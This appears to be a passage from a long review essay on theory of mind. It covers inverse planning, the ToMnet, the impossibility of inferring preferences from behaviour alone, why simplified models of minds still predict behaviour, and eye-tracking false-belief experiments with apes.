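The heuristic does almost as well on an alien's current goal because most of the paths led fairly directly to it, and only a few cases, such as the wall with a gap, separated the two. It does much worse at matching people's predictions about a new journey. If an alien has made the same detour from several starting places, people expect it to do so again, and a rule about the latest movement doesn't capture this. The heuristic's good score for the student's beliefs is less impressive than it looks, because it used weights fitted to the participants' answers and its predictions fell mostly into two clusters with little variation inside them.

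The food-truck experiments also show why beliefs, desires and effort belong in one model. When Baker and colleagues removed the possibility of false beliefs from the model, its correlation with people's judgements of desire fell to 0.72, and with their judgements of belief to about zero. When they made walking effortless in the model, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.10. A detour shows what someone hopes to find only because walking takes effort.

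These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not whether those observers were right. The aliens and the student were shapes on a screen, so they had no real goals to check the answers against. The models could also be adjusted to fit people's judgements. The best version allowed changing goals in the first two maze experiments and subgoals in the third, where a model with one fixed goal had a correlation of −0.03. The best-fitting β ranged from 0.5 to 5. Cross-validation guards against overfitting within an experiment, but it doesn't predict which kinds of goal people will consider in a new one. Baker and colleagues also left out five of the 78 food-truck scenarios, in which the student's behaviour was not consistent with rationality, so their results don't show how people interpret irrational behaviour.

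### When mistakes are not random

The parameter β allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer as they get worse. But many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose the walker wants B but always turns left out of habit. After five forks like the first one, an observer who assumes β = 1 will think the odds are about 22,000 to 1 that she wants A. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out over many forks, but a habit makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer each time. The LessWrong post *bias in rationality is much worse than noise* makes this point.

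Letting the observer estimate β as well doesn't solve the problem. Under the hypothesis that she wants B, five left turns are most likely if she chooses at random, and even then their probability is only 1 in 32. If she wants A and is very reliable, five left turns are almost certain. He will go on believing that she wants A unless he considers the possibility of a habit. Similarly, if Omar waited an hour for the next train because he couldn't bear to waste his ticket, the observer would mistakenly infer that Omar didn't mind getting home late.

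One remedy is to add known biases to the model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with particular planning biases, such as short-sightedness. This helps with the biases the modeller has thought of. They also cite a warning by Smitha Milli and colleagues that a system with a misspecified model of what a person wants can confidently make disastrous decisions.

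### Learning the model from behaviour

Another remedy is to let a machine learn how agents behave without telling it how they plan. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a neural network, the ToMnet, to do this. One part summarises an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, a second summarises its behaviour so far in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. The researchers trained the network on many different agents so that it learned what agents are generally like and how to adjust quickly to a new one.

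The agents were computer programs moving around small grids. In one experiment, each agent preferred one of four objects, and some agents received a large penalty for every step. After observing a single journey by one of these heavily penalised agents, the ToMnet could often predict the agent's next choice. If the agent had gone a long way for an orange object, the network predicted that it would do so again, but if it had taken the nearest object, the network mostly predicted that it would take whichever object was nearest next time.

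The network also detected a difference between agents that nobody had programmed it to look for. Some of the agents could see their immediate surroundings but had no memory. The ToMnet sorted these agents into two groups, and the researchers found that one group explored by following walls on the right and the other by following walls on the left. An inverse planner that assumed noisy rationality would have had to treat these habits as noise or as evidence of odd goals.

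Rabinowitz and colleagues also gave the ToMnet a version of the Sally–Anne test. Their agents had to visit a particular square before collecting the object they preferred. When an agent reached the square, there was a 10% chance that the objects would change places, and the agent could see this only if it happened nearby. After a swap out of sight, the agent at first acted as though nothing had moved. The ToMnet, which was shown the whole grid, passed the test by predicting this behaviour. Its training included swaps that agents had not seen, so it could have learned how agents act after them in the same way as it learned everything else about them. The result shows that a network can learn to allow for false beliefs from behaviour alone, but is weaker evidence that it would do so in an unfamiliar situation.

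*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists the network's need for a large amount of training data as a limitation. It also describes several variants, including ToMnet+, which predicted where an agent wanted to go with more than 80% accuracy and inferred social relationships from how agents interacted. *ToMCAT* (2025) extended the design to teams, using a single model to predict several types of teammate from different observers' points of view.

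The ToMnet can predict what an agent will do without working out what the agent wants. In the simplest experiments, the agents' preferences were easy to read from the network's summaries of the agents, but the researchers already knew those preferences and could check. With people, they would have needed another way to tell which part of a prediction came from a desire and which from a habit.

### Why behaviour does not reveal what someone wants

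Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour is not enough to work out what she wants. They call what she would do in every possible situation her policy, π. They divide whatever produces this policy into a reward function *R*, which measures how much she wants each outcome, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer already knows π, so he can predict everything she does and only has to find *p* and *R*.

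Any reward function *R* fits the policy π, because there is a planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. The walker who turned left may want A and be good at getting what she wants. She may instead have exactly the opposite desires and be reliably bad at satisfying them, or she may have no desires and simply turn left at forks like this one. In the formula for noisy rationality, changing the signs of both β and the value leaves exp(β × *value*) unchanged, so watching her at any number of forks cannot distinguish the first possibility from the second.

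When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy turns it into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a description of a person whose only wish is to do exactly what she does. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be. Similarly, adding two minus signs to a program that produces the true pair gives (−*p*, −*R*), an anti-rational planner with the opposite reward.

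The mistake could be serious. If a helper wants to act on the person's behalf but has no idea what her reward function is, then whatever he does, there is some reward function for which his regret is at least half as large as the worst regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann get this bound by applying an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

We can still predict what the walker will do. The essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which we take to predict people, from a stance we take to find out what they want so that we can satisfy it. An advertiser, or a car planning its moves around other drivers, may only need to predict. But someone who wants to help another person, or to know whether the advertiser has manipulated her, needs the second stance. If she buys something after seeing a manipulative advertisement, her behaviour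 fits both the description that she wanted it and the description that the advertisement made her act against an unchanged desire. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest the second as a definition of manipulation, which would mean putting a person in a situation where her behaviour serves her reward function badly. An observer who has only her behaviour can't tell which description is right.

### How strong the result is

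The proof assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which no real observer does. It also assumes a reasonable choice of programming language, because in a language designed for the purpose, the true pair could have the shortest program. This requirement is mild, since ordinary languages can all express a minus sign or an instruction to ignore an input very briefly. The problem remains even if a program's running time is counted as well as its length.

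The claim that the true pair is *more* complex than the absurd ones is less well supported, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They argue that a true description would have to include the size of every bias. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full description would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to infer desires from behaviour.

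These arguments show that the true pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people do act by pursuing goals in a biased way, that program might work by way of their goals and biases. Physicists still rely on simplicity, even though the history of the universe could be described as a bare list of events with no laws. On the other hand, a program can reproduce what a person does without marking any of it as a mistake. The true pair has to specify that paying more for chocolate that tastes better is a preference and that paying more after thinking of a high number is an error, which may well take extra information. I consider this part of the argument unproved.

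The opposite pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it is less alarming than it sounds.

Baker and colleagues describe their aliens as minimising costs, and an economist could describe the same aliens as maximising rewards. Switching descriptions also reverses both signs, but nobody thinks it reverses what the aliens want. The sign of *R* has meaning only if we assume that people generally move towards what they want, and that assumption is enough to exclude the opposite pair.

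An equally short assumption rules out the planner that ignores rewards. But many mixtures remain, such as a person who is rational about food and anti-rational about money, and ruling out each one takes a further assumption. The practical difficulty is therefore more that an observer will mistake some of a person's errors for tastes, or some of her tastes for errors, than that he will get all her preferences backwards.

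### What observers can add

People judge each other's desires and errors all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these normative assumptions because they include views about what counts as rational. Some appear very early in life. Liu and Spelke (2016) note that infants interpret actions using assumptions about agents' goals and physical limits. If simulation theory is right, adults can also draw on their own desires and decisions.

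Shared assumptions would explain why inverse planning matches human judgement so well, because the modellers assumed, as their participants did, that agents act efficiently. Shared assumptions don't guarantee that the judgements are correct, and they help least where people disagree about what is rational. Slovic and Tversky, whom Armstrong and Mindermann cite, found such disagreement over a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

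An observer can also ask a person what she wants. This doesn't escape the proof, because what she says is part of her behaviour, and an anti-rational agent with the opposite desires would say all the same things. Learning from her answers requires assuming that people usually know what they want and say so sincerely. That is a small assumption for what it provides, since a single sentence can reveal what someone wants in situations where no one has ever observed her. Her answers are still fallible evidence, because people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases.

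Observers can learn about a person's biases from cases in which they already know what the person wants. An experimenter could pay walkers to reach B and see whether they turn left anyway. If they do, she can allow for the habit when she watches them on their own errands. She has to assume that the payment made them want to reach B and that they have the same habit elsewhere, which may not be true in a different setting. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another method, which starts by treating a person as close to noisily rational and then adjusts the model of her planning to fit what she does. This could work well for small biases, but a large, consistent bias may still look like a preference.

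Finally, an observer might look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, in which case she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because they are good. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, in which case she estimates her chances from his confident manner and calls because they are bad. Her action is the same either way, but an observer who could read her decision procedure could tell which she wanted, provided he knew which parts of it represented the cards, Bob and winning. If the procedure were a computer program, the observer might be able to identify those parts from the variable names, but in Alice's brain he would have to work them out for himself.

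## Why an incomplete model of a mind can still predict

A friend who has played poker with Alice for years may be sure that she will call Bob's bet, without knowing whether she wants to win his money or impress him. Most everyday predictions are like this. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) points out that a human brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons, each connected to 1,000 to 10,000 others. Someone who predicts what Alice will do from one belief and one desire ignores all of this detail and most of her thoughts.

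Philosophers and psychologists have offered four main, compatible explanations for why an incomplete model of a mind can still predict behavior. Attributing a single mental state can replace many separate rules. People's goals and circumstances often leave them few sensible options. Crude shortcuts are often good enough. People also make themselves predictable by following shared norms.

### One state instead of many rules

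In 1959 the psychologist Neal Miller used thirsty rats to explain why a scientist might assume an unobservable state. A rat becomes thirsty if it goes without water, eats dry food or receives an injection of salt solution. It then drinks more, presses a bar faster to get water, and tolerates more bitter quinine in its water. Linking each of these three causes directly to each of the three responses takes nine links, but linking each cause to thirst and thirst to each response takes only six. In general, *n* causes and *m* responses need *n* × *m* direct links, but only *n* + *m* if one state lies between them, so ten of each would need 20 links instead of 100.

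The psychologist Andrew Whiten applied this idea to theory of mind, for example in a commentary on Heyes's *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998). An observer can treat many circumstances as equivalent because each puts someone in the same state of knowledge, and can then draw many predictions from that state. Omar might learn from the departure board, an announcement or a text message that his train is cancelled. In each case, he'll stay away from the platform, look for another way home, and tell Ruth the train is cancelled if she phones to ask. If the station puts up a new screen in its café, Ruth can make the same predictions about people who look at it once she learns that they find out about cancellations that way.

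Twenty numbers can't describe every possible table of 100, so this simplification depends on an assumption about the rat, or about Omar. Suppose the strength of each link is the effect of the cue on thirst multiplied by the effect of thirst on the response. Then if a day without water increases a rat's drinking twice as much as a meal of dry food does, it must also have twice the effect on bar-pressing and on the tolerance of quinine.

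Miller had already found a case where the assumption fails. In 1950 he and two colleagues reported that rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus ate more than other rats, but worked less hard for food and were quicker to refuse food containing quinine. Anyone who used a single state called "hunger" to predict all three responses would have got at least one wrong.

### When the saving is a false economy

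A state between cues and responses doesn't reduce the number of links when there is little to connect. Two cues and two responses take four links with or without the state, and with a single response the state adds a link. An observer who sees only one response also can't find out whether the state exists. Elliott Sober proposed a test for such hidden states in *Black box inference* (1998), and explained in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018) why it needs at least two responses. Imagine a group of rats that have all gone without water for twelve hours. If the deprivation acts separately on drinking and bar-pressing, knowing how much a rat drank won't help predict how fast it will press. If it acts on both through a thirst that varies from rat to rat, the rats that drink more should also press faster. The test can still mislead, because a healthier rat may do more of everything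 regardless of thirst.

For prediction, the number of states matters less than the number of adjustable parameters, which are the quantities a modeller has to estimate from the data. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, relies here on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who found a way to estimate how well a model fitted to old data will predict new data of the same kind:

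score = log P(*data* | *best-fitting version of the model*) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter never makes the fit to the old data worse and usually improves it, partly by fitting noise in the sample. Subtracting *k* corrects for this.

Sober imagines chimpanzees that can deliver food to themselves, to a neighbour, to both or to neither. In his made-up figures, they feed both on 49% of occasions, only themselves on 46%, only the neighbour on 3% and nobody on 2%, so they seem to have a slight preference for feeding the neighbour. A model in which they care only about themselves leaves out this preference, treating the first two percentages as equal and the last two as equal. Yet if the percentages stay the same as the data accumulate, the selfish model has the best score until there are about 780 observations. Before then, there are too few observations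 to measure the concern for others well, so leaving it out gives a better score even if it is real. Sober notes that a model known to be false can be expected to predict better than one known to be true.

Someone who has met Omar only a few times is in a similar position. She may predict him better by assuming that he only wants to get home than by allowing for his pride, his thrift and his mixed feelings about buses, since she would have to guess how strong each is.

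Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, argues that an observer can get the same simplification from a non-mental concept such as detection, in the sense in which litmus paper detects acid. An animal that wants to steal food might group hiding behind a rock with keeping quiet because both prevent a rival from detecting it, without any idea that the rival sees, hears or knows anything. Compression explains why an intermediate state between cues and responses is useful, but it doesn't settle the separate dispute over whether apes represent that state as a belief.

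### Goals absorb the details

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who knows all the relevant physics. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. The human infers from her side of the conversation that her husband will be home within the hour, that he is bringing his boss to dinner, and that she wants him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human therefore predicts that a car will stop outside within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including those that make the husband brake in time to avoid a collision five miles from the house. The Martian cannot explain how the human succeeded without these calculations.

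The human could ignore the near-collision because the husband would deal with it himself. Someone pursuing a goal corrects for whatever gets in his way, which is why many different journeys end in the same place. An observer who knows the goal can often predict the result without predicting any of the corrections or knowing how the person's brain produces them.

People's goals determine only roughly what they do. Dennett admits that nobody can use goals to predict a trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words, though we might be confident that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. If we know that a player wants to win, we can rule out most of her moves, but we can't tell which one she will choose.

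Circumstances can also matter more than the traits and values an observer would ask about. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to another building to give a short talk. Each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Among those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those just on time and 10% of those who believed they were late. Students about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan were not significantly more likely to help than the others. The groups were small, but an observer who knew only how much time each student had could have predicted much of what happened.

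### What the Martians would miss

Dennett's Martians come from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that beings far cleverer than us could predict everything we do from physics, without ever treating us as having beliefs. Dennett held that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Nozick's case seems to imply that we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves. Dennett replies with an argument about a stockbroker:

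1. The Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors.
2. Indefinitely many other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had almost the same effect on the market.
3. Observers who don't see that these movements are interchangeable have missed a real pattern, because the pattern supports generalisations and predictions.
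4. Only a description in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions captures this pattern.
5. The Martians would therefore miss something objective about human beings, however accurate their predictions were.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. The Martians could repeat their calculation with different finger movements, find that the market did much the same each time, and name the whole class of movements. Dennett could answer that they had rediscovered the intention to buy shares under another name. That seems fair if the name also helps them predict what the broker will do when the line is busy or the price jumps. The argument then shows that there is a pattern that a physical description alone doesn't identify, and that talking about beliefs is an easy way to capture it, but it doesn't rule out that another vocabulary could do the same.

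The pattern must also help us predict something we didn't already know. Dennett considers treating a lectern as if it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already, and Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposes the stricter rule that we should use concepts like belief and desire only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat would fail this test, since someone who understands its one simple mechanism gains nothing by also attributing to it a belief about the temperature.

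The pattern also has gaps, because nobody is perfectly rational or remembers everything. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes when that person is self-deceived or seems to hold contradictory beliefs. The incomplete model fails in such cases, and a more careful version of it would fail too.

### Whether everyday psychology is any good

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology, is a poor theory. It doesn't explain sleep, mental illness, differences in intelligence, or how someone hits a moving car with a snowball. He thought it had hardly improved since the ancient Greeks and fit badly with what neuroscientists had learned about the brain. He expected a better theory to replace it.

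Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied in 1985 that a theory of why people act as they do doesn't also have to explain sleep. They also thought that folk psychology had changed, since people now readily explain actions by unconscious beliefs. Churchland's list shows how much the theory leaves out, but someone who sees a boy hit a car with a snowball can predict that he'll run when the driver gets out, without knowing how he aimed it. Even if Churchland is right that the theory is false, people could still predict well with it, just as sailors navigated well by treating the stars as points on a sphere around the Earth.

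Adam Morton objects in *Folk Psychology is Not a Predictive Device* (1996) that folk psychology is mainly for helping people cooperate, not for prediction. He argues that it is hard to predict what a person will do from a few of her beliefs and desires, because her action depends on all the others too. But two people who want to cooperate need some idea of what the other will do, and predictions like the one about Mrs Gardner's visitors are the kind they need. The other beliefs and desires rarely make such predictions wrong, because most of them have no bearing on whether to bring home a bottle of wine.

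### Traits, stereotypes and past behaviour

Many successful predictions don't require attributing beliefs or desires. People predict others from their character traits, social roles, group memberships, situation and past behavior, and attributing beliefs is only one method among several. Andrews calls this view "reading people, not minds" in *Do Apes Read Minds?*. For example, someone can predict that a punctual colleague will be at a meeting by nine without thinking about what she believes.

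In the maze experiment by Roth and colleagues, participants explained their predictions about which way the agent would turn. Whether or not they had seen where the book was, they mentioned the agent's earlier movements or their own habits and hunches more often than anyone's beliefs. A typical explanation was "Because he kept turning right on the search."

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed research on personality and found that trait measures seldom correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that behaviour looks much more consistent when researchers average it over many days. Predictions from traits, like those from goals, are therefore more accurate when they leave out detail. A trait predicts how often someone will be late this year much better than whether she'll be late today.

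Stereotypes can also help when they contain some truth. Eyal and colleagues cite research suggesting that stereotypes about age are fairly accurate, so a young person who sets them aside may judge an older person less accurately. But an average is a poor guide to any one member of a varied group, and anyone who keeps relying on it after learning more about the individual ignores better evidence.

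Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind is a shortcut that can predict some of what a mistaken person will do. The observer first groups movements into actions aimed at goals. She also tracks which objects a person has "encountered", meaning roughly those that were close to him, in the light and not behind anything. She takes him to "register" each object at the place where he last encountered it, and expects his actions on it to succeed only if it is still there. If it has moved, she expects him to act as though it hadn't, which is enough to pass the Sally–Anne test.

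Registration is simpler than belief because it connects only a person, an object and a place, without including how the object appears to that person. Suppose a man doesn't realise that the masked guest across the room is his dentist. He has encountered one person in one place, so the minimal system can't represent that he would greet the dentist but not the guest. Jason Low and Joseph Watts looked for this limit in 2013, using an object that was red on one side and blue on the other, so that an observer could think there were two objects. Adults could say where the observer would reach, but their first glances didn't anticipate it, although they did in an ordinary false-belief task. Butterfill and Apperly had predicted this pattern. The evidence isn't secure, since other researchers have struggled to repeat several experiments based on anticipatory glances.

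A contributor to the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly* asks whether animals that seem to track registrations really do, or whether they track only the visible signs that accompany them. The answer matters for deciding what an animal understands, but it matters less for explaining why the animal's predictions succeed, because the signs and the registrations occur together in familiar surroundings.

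### People who make themselves predictable

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think that we can predict other people in large part because they make themselves easier to predict. McGeer compares folk psychology to the rules of a game. Chess players can anticipate each other partly because both have learned to play chess, and would correct anyone who moved a rook diagonally. Similarly, children learn to be people whom others can understand in terms of beliefs and desires. Someone who says he believes the shop is open, then won't go because it is closed, owes his friends an explanation.

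Imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms make people alike, a process Zawidzki calls mindshaping. He argues that working out which of the many possible beliefs and desires lie behind someone's behaviour would be too slow and unreliable for people who need to coordinate, but that relatively simple mindreading is enough once people are alike.

Dennett gives an example of this, though he uses it to make a different point. A man who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy may not have wanted anything so specific before he spoke. Once he has stated this desire, he has a reason to stick to it, since he wants to be a man of his word. The waiter can now predict what he will accept because the order helped create the preference. Mrs Gardner's husband is easier to predict after the call for the same reason.

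Children seem eager to conform. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, using some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent and the useless steps were obvious, the chimpanzees left them out but the children still copied them. In experiments by Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues, three-year-olds protested when a puppet broke the rules of a game they had just learned. These experiments show that children copy and enforce norms, but they didn't measure how much easier this makes children to predict.

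If mindshaping matters, people should find it harder to understand those who grew up with different norms. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found that people recognised emotional expressions from their own national, ethnic or regional group about nine percentage points more accurately than those from other groups. Zawidzki would expect a difference in this direction, but practice with familiar faces could also explain it, and recognising an expression is different from predicting an action.

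Mindshaping can't be the whole explanation. A trapper can predict a fox by thinking about what it wants and what it has noticed, even though no one has taught the fox to behave in ways trappers can understand. Ruth also can't learn from norms whether Omar has heard of the coach.

### How accurately people read each other

People's knowledge of each other's thoughts is poor when measured directly. The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the best-known method of measuring it. They secretly film two people waiting together in a room, then tell them about the film and ask for consent to use it. Each person watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Each then watches the recording again while the experimenter stops it at the moments the other person marked, and guesses what the other person wrote. Judges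 give a guess two points if it has essentially the same content as the report, one if it is similar and none if it is different.

In *Mindwise* (2014), Nicholas Epley reports that when people guess each other's passing thoughts, strangers earn on average about 20% of the possible points, and close friends and married couples no more than about 35%. The test is demanding, because the guesses are compared with reports that may be incomplete. But it also suggests why someone who reads thoughts poorly can still predict actions well. A husband may not know that his wife was worrying about her shoes during their conversation, but still know when she'll be home.

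Most people expect that trying harder to see things from another person's side will help them understand that person. Eyal and colleagues described one of eight tests of interpersonal understanding to each of 336 people. Some tests involved reading emotions from eyes, faces or postures, or telling fake smiles from real ones. Others involved predicting which films, activities, jokes or products a romantic partner would like. About 68% of respondents expected people told to put themselves in the other person's shoes to do better than people given no such instruction, while 16% expected them to do worse.

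Eyal and colleagues then ran 25 experiments, using these tests and several others, such as telling lies from truth. Participants who received the instruction said they tried harder to take the other person's perspective, and they were sometimes more confident in their answers. Their accuracy didn't reliably improve and, if anything, was slightly lower overall. In a final experiment, people who learned the other person's views through conversation became more accurate, while those who only imagined the other person's perspective did not.

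The instruction did make people less egocentric, but relying less on one's own view improves a prediction only if the other person's view is different and one has something better to put in its place. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Stephen Hoch in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them. In earlier studies, taking another's perspective often seemed to increase accuracy because the researchers had chosen people known to disagree, such as buyers and sellers.

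Participants without the instruction were presumably thinking about the other person's mind too, so these experiments show only that extra effort with the same information adds little, not that theory of mind is useless for prediction. Participants seem to have mainly lacked facts about the other person. A conversation supplies those facts and may also commit her to what she has said.

### A model detailed enough to be someone

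A predictor with far more information and computing power might try to reproduce a person's reasoning step by step to find out how she would answer a question nobody had asked her. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that such a model might itself be a person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this danger "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a machine that creates vast numbers of conscious simulated people to learn about human psychology and destroys them once they are no longer useful.

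The argument depends on three assumptions: that reproducing someone's thinking in detail would sometimes be the best way to predict her, that moral status depends on how a mind works and not on what it is made of, and that a computer could work in the relevant way. If all three are true, a model used to test how a person would react to terrible news might itself be someone receiving that news, and deleting the model afterwards might be killing someone.

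As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposed a test that would clear a computation only if it was certainly not a person. The test could reject many harmless computations, as long as it never cleared a person and still left the machine enough models to work with. Designing such a test is easier than defining what a person is, because nobody would have to settle the difficult cases. But it still requires knowing some feature that every person has and that a useful predictive model can lack.

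Some philosophers reject the assumption about computers. John Searle argued that a simulated storm leaves nothing wet, and that a simulated mind need not understand or feel anything. A more practical objection is that useful predictions rarely need so much detail. The human in Dennett's contest predicted the car and the wine without reproducing anyone's reasoning, and Akaike's theorem implies that extra detail makes predictions worse when there are too few data to estimate it. A detailed copy of one woman's reasoning would also need her memories and current mood, which the predictor usually lacks.

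This makes the danger less likely in ordinary cases but doesn't remove it. Bostrom's machine runs simulations to learn about people in general, so its simulated people needn't match anyone in particular, and it might have so much computing power that it had no reason to economise. Nobody knows how detailed a simulation would have to be to create a person. When Ruth imagines what Omar will do, she runs a small part of his reasoning in her own head, and no one supposes that a second Omar exists while she does it. If simulation theory is right, she does this by briefly using her own mind as a model of his. A machine without a mind like hers would have to build one to do the same.

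## Belief attribution or behaviour rules in apes, infants and language models

Ruth can try to explain how she worked out what Omar would do, but a chimpanzee or a one-year-old can't, and a language model's account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. Researchers usually have to infer from the predictions alone whether the predictor represents someone's mental states or relies on behaviour rules. Some psychologists and philosophers think no result from the usual experiments could distinguish the two.

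### The logical problem

Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee takes a banana when a board hides it from a dominant chimpanzee, but leaves it alone when nothing is in the way. Brian Hare and his colleagues found in 2000 that chimpanzees do behave like this, and it is natural to conclude that they know what others can see. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli, writing with Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn, denied that such results support this conclusion at all. Their argument goes by the name of the logical problem. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets it out and rejects it. In outline:

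1. Nobody can observe a mental state. An animal that thinks another one sees the banana must infer this from cues, such as open eyes and a clear line from them to the banana.
2. To use this inference, the animal must also know what a dominant chimpanzee that sees food tends to do, which is to take it.
3. An animal that knows both of these things has all it needs to link the cues to the behaviour directly: dominant chimpanzees take food that lies on a clear line from their eyes.
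4. So for every hypothesis that an animal made a prediction by attributing a mental state, there is another hypothesis that it used the direct rule, and both lead us to expect the same behaviour.
5. A result that we should expect on both hypotheses doesn't favour either.
6. Such experiments therefore provide no evidence that animals attribute mental states.

The philosopher Robert Lurz turned the fourth step into a procedure, which Buckner quotes in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*. The procedure is to start with any explanation that credits an animal with thinking about a mental state, and replace that thought with the cues on which the animal would have to base it. Penn and Povinelli don't deny that chimpanzees act as if they understood seeing, but they treat the direct rule as a null hypothesis that researchers must reject before claiming anything more.

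Halina replies that the argument proves too much. In 1958 the philosopher Carl Hempel described a "theoretician's dilemma": if a theory about unobservable things successfully connects one observation with another, a law could connect them directly, so the theory seems unnecessary. Few people would stop believing in electrons for this reason. Adult humans can't observe other people's beliefs directly either, so a sceptic could apply Lurz's recipe whenever an adult correctly attributes a belief.

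She also thinks that several experiments together can provide evidence that no single one can, which is the compression argument applied to evidence instead of learning. Chimpanzees treat a competitor as unable to see food when the competitor faces away, has its eyes closed or is behind an opaque barrier. If the only thing these situations share is that the competitor can't see the food, the best explanation is that the chimpanzees are responding to that. A sceptic can add a separate rule for each situation, but usually only after the results are in.

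The reply works well against a list of separate rules but less well against a single abstract one. Lurz argues that a rule about "direct line of gaze" covers many of the results. A turned head, a closed eyelid and a wooden board all interrupt a straight line from the eye to the food. Halina answers that researchers have controlled for such cues, for example by having chimpanzees choose between approaches that a person would or wouldn't be able to see. But a sceptic can still explain a great deal with this one rule, because it also covers lines of gaze that a person *would* have.

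### What apes expect a mistaken man to do

Tracking what others believe should be harder to mimic with behaviour rules than tracking what they see, because a false belief can outlast the view that produced it. Apes had failed false-belief tests that required them to choose, for example, which container to take food from. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) used a method developed for infants that requires no choice. An eye tracker recorded where chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked while they watched short films.

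In one film, a person in a gorilla suit steals a man's stone and hides it in, say, the left-hand box of two. The stone later moves to the right-hand box, and then the gorilla takes it away while the man is out of the room. The man comes back and reaches towards a point midway between the boxes, and the film stops before he touches either. Some apes saw a version in which the man watches the stone move before he leaves, so he should search on the right. Others saw one in which he leaves before it moves, so he should search on the left. An ape that looked at the last place the stone had been would look to the right in both versions, which is wrong in the second. Another film had the same structure, except that the gorilla himself hid in one of two haystacks.

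In 2017 the researchers added a control film, to which the last row of the table refers.

| Film | Apes tested | Looked at either place | Looked first at the place that fits the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in a haystack | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Stone in a box | 30 | 22 | 17 |
| Stone in a box, with shapes instead of actors | 43 | 22 | 14 |

The haystack result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.098), but the box result is less likely to be (p = 0.016). In each version of the story, the 29 apes that saw both films also looked first at the correct place significantly more often than at the wrong one. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that the apes could have used the rule that agents search for an object where they last saw it.

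The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thought even this might credit the apes with too much. In *Apes Submentalise* (2017), she pointed out that the man wore a bright green shirt. When the green reappeared, it could have reminded the apes of where the stone was when they last saw green. They would then look at the correct box without expecting anybody to do anything. Heyes suggested replacing the actors with coloured shapes, since such a cue should work just as well without people.

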